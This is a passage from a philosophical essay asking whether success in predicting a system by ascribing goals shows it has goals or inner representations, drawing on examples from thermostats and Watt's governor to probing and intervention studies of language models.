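Another group of critics holds that only systems that keep themselves in existence have goals of their own. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all reach a stable or recurring pattern, so stability alone isn't enough for a system to have goals. A thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees because its user set it to 20, and its survival doesn't depend on the temperature. A cell's membrane and enzymes wear out, and the cell replaces them through processes that depend on those same parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that this takes time, because the parts act, decay and need replacing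 at different rates, so a snapshot of a cell can't show what makes it alive.

They distinguish four conditions that other writers often treat as one. A system is *autonomous* if it rebuilds the parts and processes that hold it together while taking in matter from outside, and *goal-directed* if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an *agent* if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It is *open-ended* if it can change what staying viable involves. They don't treat these conditions as a hierarchy, or claim that internal purpose alone is enough to separate every organism from every machine.

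This account is attractive because it explains why some outcomes matter to the system itself. Running out of food is bad for a cell whatever anyone thinks, whereas a cold room is bad only for the people in it. The account also implies that the accidental duplicate desires water as soon as it exists, because its body needs water and acts to get it.

But living things often pursue goals at the cost of their own survival. A female octopus of many species stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. An observer can predict her well by assuming that she wants to protect the eggs, but protecting them doesn't help her survive. Those who tie goals to self-maintenance could reply that she helps to maintain her family line, but then they are explaining her goal by why the behaviour persisted among her ancestors, much as Millikan does. Or they could say that a system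 has to maintain itself to have any goals, but can then have other kinds of goals too. They would then need to explain where those come from.

### A thermostat, a lightning bolt and a chess program

The table shows how each account would judge three systems that observers can predict, at least a little, by ascribing goals to them.

| What a goal requires | Thermostat | Lightning | Chess program |
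|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability from the intentional stance | Just about | At most a little | Yes |
| The right causes inside | Barely, if at all | No | Yes, if it compares moves; no, if it only looks them up |
| The right history | Has only its makers' purposes | No | Perhaps, if it learned by winning; otherwise has only its makers' purposes |
| Keeping itself in existence | No | No | No |

The thermostat is a poor candidate for agency on every account except Dennett's. Its causes are too simple for Chai and Railton to see much agency in it, since they find little even in a nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in the lowest of their three classes in one passage and in the middle class in another, but a thermostat fails their test either way. It does better on a historical account, since its metal strip has the job of indicating the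 temperature and is there because it does that job, although the job comes from the manufacturer.

Lightning fails to count as an agent for different reasons. Electric charge moves down from a cloud along branching channels, and most of the current follows whichever channel connects with the ground first. Conditions near the tip of each channel determine where it goes next, so an electrician can make lightning take a worse route. Nothing compares the routes, and no process of selection has favoured bolts that found good ones. Lightning also uses up the difference in charge that produces it, so it doesn't sustain itself.

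The critics would disagree about the chess program. One that searches through possible moves has many of the capacities on Chai and Railton's list, at least while it is playing, even if it makes the same winning move as a program that looks it up in a table. The historical account gives more reason to ascribe goals to a program that learned the game than to one whose programmers wrote every rule. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, which reached championship level by playing against itself and became better as its developers removed human input. It makes many of its moves because similar moves led to wins. But winning does nothing to repair its circuits or pay for its electricity, so checkmate is not a goal of its own on the self-maintenance account.

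How strongly successful predictions support ascribing a goal to a system depends on what having a goal requires. If it requires the right internal causes, a chess program that beats strong opponents from thousands of unfamiliar positions provides good evidence of a goal, because no lookup table could hold all the replies. If it requires a history of learning or selection, the same games are weaker evidence, because a programmer might have written the rules by hand. If it requires self-maintenance, the games are hardly evidence at all, because a chess program can be easy to predict and still depend on someone else to keep it running.

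## Does predictive success show that there are representations inside?

A chess program that compares moves and one that looks them up can be equally easy to predict. Many inner-state realists nevertheless think the success of the intentional stance is evidence about what is inside people. They think the stance works because our brains contain states that stand for things in the world and combine much as words do in sentences.

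### Two patterns

Dennett separates two claims that he thinks many people confuse. The first is that people's behaviour contains a real pattern, which observers can describe by ascribing beliefs and desires. He thinks the success of the intentional stance puts this beyond doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. If a woman believes there is milk in the fridge, for example, her brain would have a state with one part that stands for the milk and another that stands for the fridge. An observer can doubt that such a state exists and still expect her to go to the fridge when she wants milk.

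In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett gave the example of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. An opponent could have used this description to plan against the program, but the program contained no instruction to move the queen early. It represented many other things explicitly, and the habit resulted from how it used them.

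Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system must represent whatever it applies its rules to, such as the positions of the pieces, but need not represent every rule or tendency it follows. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the inference from prediction to representation. An observer who successfully predicts a system by ascribing a belief to it can't assume that this particular belief matches anything inside the system.

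Dennett also mentions a behaviourist explanation of the first pattern, which uses no inner sentences. On this view, a man wants ice cream if eating it has rewarded him in the past and so given him a tendency to get more. Observers who know nothing about his past can still guess at this tendency, and they express the guess by saying what he wants. Dennett objects that even if this explanation is true, we learn very little from it about how anything inside the man controls the tendency.

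### The argument for a language of thought

Fodor thought his theory that we think in sentences of an inner language explained several things, including why anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This would be a strange coincidence if the two thoughts had nothing in common, but it is easy to explain if they consist of the same parts in a different order.

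An inner language would also explain how a physical mechanism can reason. Suppose a woman believes that her keys are in her bag or in her coat, and then finds that they aren't in her bag. If her brain stores these beliefs as structured symbols, it can reach the right conclusion by a mechanical rule that deletes one half of an "or" sentence when the negation of that half is also stored. Like a computer, the brain could apply this rule by detecting only the shapes of the symbols. The structure of her beliefs would then explain both why she looks in her coat and why it is sensible to look there.

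Dennett's own version of the argument starts from the fact that the brain manages to avoid a combinatorial explosion. He thinks this requires some compact system of representation that the brain can extend almost without limit, and that human language is the only such system we know. He sums up the argument as "what else could it be?"

The strength of such an argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for alternatives. Dennett noted in 1981 that every detailed model of an inner language had itself run into combinatorial explosion. Since then, engineers have trained artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units with adjustable connections, to translate and hold conversations without giving them any inner sentences. Fodor's supporters can reply that the networks may have developed something equivalent during training, which is possible, but someone would have to examine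 the networks' internal workings to find out.

Language may also make the theory look more obvious than it is. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans, and a waiter who asks how many. The customer had no number in mind, but if the waiter insists, the customer has to name one and then has an interest in getting exactly that many. Dennett warns that such cases can make us think beliefs and desires are sentences stored in the head.

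If there were no matching pattern in the brain, Dennett would still say that the woman who goes to the fridge believes there is milk in it, while some realists would conclude that nobody has beliefs. Most people would probably side with Dennett, as they would about the imaginary brain scan, but their opinion is not evidence for or against the existence of the pattern.

### What does a state have to do to represent something?

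A scientist who could observe every cell in the woman's brain would still need to know which states to count as representations. Dennett answers that an internal state is a representation only because of its role in regulating an intentional system's behaviour. Once observers find that the intentional stance works on something, they try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. On his view, it is fairly easy to get from predictive success to representations, because the success guides how observers label the states.

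In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey thinks that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to say what job it does *as* a representation, and why describing it merely as a cause would leave something out. For example, the movement of a gun's firing pin reliably indicates that someone has pulled the trigger, and it makes the gun fire. But the pin is one link in a chain of causes, and nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many states scientists call representations are no different.

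He is more sympathetic to states that work like maps. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a toy car steered through a maze by a pin that follows a slot cut in a card. The car gets through because the slot has the same shape as the route. With the wrong card, the car crashes, and it is natural to say that the card misrepresents the maze.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives an account that covers more cases. Shea starts with a task that a system performs reliably because of evolution, learning or something similar, and asks how the system does it. If it succeeds because an internal state correlates with some condition in the world, or because a set of states mirrors the relations between things, then those states represent the condition or the things. For example, a rat may find its way home because the connections between cells in its brain mirror the distances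 between places. The cells represent those places because the rat wouldn't get home if the correspondence broke down.

Frances Egan has argued since the 1990s that what a state represents is a *gloss*, which theorists add for their own purposes. The scientific theory describes a mechanism and the mathematical function it computes. A theorist then connects the mathematics to something we already understand, such as seeing an edge or catching a fly. Suppose a frog flicks its tongue when a certain state occurs in its brain. Someone who studies frogs' diets may say that this state represents food, while someone who studies their eyes may say that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. On Egan's view, both may be right for their own purposes, and nothing in the mechanism makes one description better than the other.

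### The arms of a steam engine

James Watt's centrifugal governor, an eighteenth-century device, shows how differently these accounts apply. It keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed as the load and steam pressure change. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

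If the arms hinge at the centre of the spindle and we ignore the weight of the linkage, the angle at which they settle is given by:

cos(angle from vertical) = *g* / (arm length × speed²)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and the speed is in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at about 53 degrees when it turns 70 times. Someone who knows the formula can therefore work out the speed from the angle.

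An observer who knows nothing about the arms of Watt's governor can predict the engine's behaviour by assuming that it wants to run at 60 turns a minute and opens the valve when it believes it is running too slowly. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor nevertheless contains no representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that measures the speed, compares it with a stored target, calculates how far to move the valve and then moves it. Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine's speed and the arms continuously affect each other, and a pair of equations describes the whole process without referring to representations.

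Van Gelder also pointed out that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. If someone disconnects the machinery the engine drives and the speed jumps from 60 to 70, the arms are still at 34 degrees for a moment, which is the angle for 60.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. The valve can respond to the speed only through the angle, and Watt put the arms there to stand in for the speed. If a representation must be able to misrepresent, the delay supports Bechtel's case, because when the engine suddenly speeds up, the angle briefly indicates a speed lower than the actual one.

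By Shea's standard, Bechtel seems to be right, at least if an engineer's purpose can give a device its task. The governor keeps the speed steady because the angle of its arms correlates with the speed. Ramsey's test suggests that Bechtel is wrong, because the arms seem to work like a firing pin, in that the flywheel moves them and they move the valve. But this isn't certain, since higher angles match higher speeds across the whole range, which makes the arms a very simple map. Egan could say that the equations describe everything the governor does, and that "the angle represents the speed" is a gloss that helps explain to an apprentice what the arms are for.

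All three verdicts are compatible with the same predictions, so predicting the engine more successfully couldn't settle which is right. The case for a represented *goal* is weaker still. The computerised governor stores the number 60, but nothing in Watt's governor stands for the speed it maintains. That speed results from the weight of the balls, the length of the arms and their connection to the valve. An observer can predict the engine by ascribing a belief and a desire to it, even though at most the belief matches a separate state inside.

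Horibe and Suzuki describe "good regulator" theory, which holds that anything that successfully regulates a system must be a model of that system. If this is right, observers can infer a representation directly from success. But Horibe and Suzuki make the same objection to it as to the free energy principle, that the model may exist only in the observer's description, as it does with Braitenberg vehicles.

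### Finding information is not enough

Suppose an engineer fits a second pair of arms to the spindle and doesn't connect them to the valve. Anyone can read the engine's speed from them as accurately as from the first pair, but if the engineer removes them, the engine will run just as before. Information that an observer can decode from a system may have no effect on what the system does.

In brains, it is much harder to tell which parts control behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in early home computers such as the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip was used in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors (tiny electronic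 switches). Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours: starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 prevented all three games from starting. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games but not the others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two digits, which one game happened to need at that point and another didn't. Jonas and Kording therefore knew that it would be wrong to conclude, as an observer might, that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

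Next they looked for transistors whose activity varied with something on the screen. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot displayed. If these had been brain cells, many researchers would have said they were tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five examples they presented directly helped set the brightness, and suspected that the connection came from differences between stages of the game.

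They also used a standard statistical method to reduce the activity of the whole chip during Space Invaders to six underlying signals, and compared these with 25 signals that engineers know the chip uses. One of the six matched the chip's internal clock, and another matched the signal for whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. So the method had found information that the chip really used. But we learn very little from these two signals about how the chip runs a game.

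Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor, and that they tested only how the games started up, not how they ran. Damaging the chip might have been more informative if they had tested better-chosen behaviours, such as doing the same sum repeatedly. Even so, if these methods can wrongly identify one of a chip's 3,510 identical switches as specialised, a successful decoding from a brain needs further support before anyone calls it a representation.

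### Is the information in the network or in the probe?

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can also record every unit's activity. To find out what information this activity carries, they often train a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some property from it. If a probe can predict from a language model's activity whether a word is a noun or a verb, the researchers may conclude that the model represents parts of speech.

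But the probe might have learned to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, because the researchers had just made them up. A probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

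Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its *selectivity*.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest (linear) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally good at finding parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was nearly as good at learning nonsense, so its success with parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which part of a network seems to represent something. With the simplest probe, accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher for the second.

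Control tasks may be a poor comparison for tasks in which context matters, because the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task. Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. Control tasks help to show that the information is in the network and not only in the probe, but they don't test whether the network uses it. A selective probe would also give good results on the second pair of arms on the steam engine.

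### A detector for goals

A probe could in principle look for goals as well as parts of speech. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to train a program to recognise goal-directed systems. To get examples, they described ways of producing policies that they expected to be more or less goal-directed. The least goal-directed policies choose actions at random. Others come close to the best possible result for a randomly chosen reward function. The most goal-directed do this for a *sparse* reward function, which rewards only a few outcomes, so a system usually has to look further ahead to reach them. A sparse reward function is also simpler to describe, which helps to exclude contrived goals.

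The program, called a classifier, learns to tell which of two methods produced a policy. If it thinks that the more goal-directed method did so with probability *p*, and the two methods were equally likely at the outset, then:

goal-directedness = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A probability of 80% gives a score of 4, and a probability of 50% gives a score of 1.

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse rewards with something they considered similar. They further trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematical word problems, giving some copies feedback on every word or piece of a word in the text and others feedback on only one, chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to identify the kind of copy from its internal activity, and tested it on copies trained with different mathematical problems. The classifier generally put these copies in the right order, with those that received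 feedback on ten words or pieces of words falling between the two extremes. Xu and Rivera report that an accuracy of more than 70% is possible.

This shows that the training method left traces in the models that weren't specific to one set of problems. Calling those traces goals is a much bigger step. All the copies were learning to predict text, and feedback on fewer words doesn't obviously make a model look further ahead. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up features of the training process in general, and call their results "not conclusive". They also had no independent way to check which models were goal-directed.

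In a separate experiment, their approach failed one of the few checks available. They trained a simulated taxi to deliver passengers and gave a classifier its policy rather than any internal activity. They then changed 70 or 80 of the taxi's actions so that it got stuck in loops. The classifier should have rated the altered taxi as much less goal-directed, but the rating stayed about the same. The classifier seemed to be responding to something simpler, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was.

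Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a common internal signature, since systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. Their own probes, applied to the weights of small networks, did no better than chance at identifying which of two tasks each network had learned. A better probe might succeed, but their objection shows the risk of training one on a few examples of goal-directed systems. The probe may learn internal features specific to those examples and miss a system that pursues the same goal in another way.

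### Changing what a system represents

The engineer whose governor has two pairs of arms can find out which pair affects the engine's speed by moving them. If he lifts the pair connected to the valve while the engine is running at the right speed, the valve closes and the engine slows down, as it would if it "believed" it was going too fast. Lifting the other pair has no such effect. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by decoding a state, changing it and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

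*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines this method with probes. Language models often do better on a problem if they write out their reasoning before answering. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers transplanted internal states from such reasoning and recorded which transplants recovered the right answer. They then trained probes to distinguish the states that worked from those that didn't.

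States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting where a state came from. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes with the "worked" and "failed" labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 of the main comparisons, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where perfection is 0.5 above guessing. The probes were therefore detecting something connected with what the states do, not only where they occur. But a transplant moves a whole state, so its success doesn't reveal what the state represents.

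In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity associated with the word "rabbit" before the model started the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed it and added activity associated with "green", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "green".

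This is closer to what an inner-state realist hopes to find. An observer could have predicted the middle of the line by supposing that the model was aiming for "rabbit", and the researchers found a state that stood for that outcome in advance. Changing the state changed both the outcome and the words the model used to get there. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method for tracing a model's internal steps gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a planned rhyme is a very short-lived goal.

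### What is left for the observer to decide

Intervention can show that a state causes the behaviour, which prediction alone can't do. It doesn't automatically show that the state represents anything. Pushing a gun's firing pin makes the gun go off, for example, but the pin doesn't represent anything. Disabling a part is even weaker evidence, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" show. The evidence is stronger when changing one state changes many different actions in ways that make sense together. If a scientist could alter where a fox thinks a rabbit is, the fox should look, run and dig in the new place. Altering one stored reply in Block's conversation machine, by contrast, would change only that reply.

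In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found effects of this kind in a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without being shown a board or told the rules. Using probes, they could still identify from its internal activity which squares held black or white discs. When they changed that activity so that a probe indicated a different colour on one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Since one disc can affect the legality of several moves, this is good evidence that the network was using something like a picture of the board.

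Li and colleagues' simplest probes did badly at finding black and white discs, but in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that simple probes worked very well when they were used to find the current player's discs and the opponent's discs. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so both fit the network's behaviour. The second is easier to decode, but that is a good reason to prefer it only if we think a simple probe should be able to read what a network represents easily.

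Changing a state may not help us choose between two interpretations if both imply the same effects. The coin-counting machine that Virgo and colleagues describe can be interpreted as holding a belief at odds of 8 to 1 or of 27 to 1, and raising its counter by one makes sense under both interpretations. Similarly, a scientist who stimulates the right cells in the frog can make it flick its tongue at nothing, which proves that the cells' activity controls the tongue. But the scientist needs a theory of representation to say whether they represent food or a small, dark, moving thing. Shea would ask which condition explains how the tongue-flicking succeeds in feeding frogs, while Egan would ask what the scientist is trying to explain.
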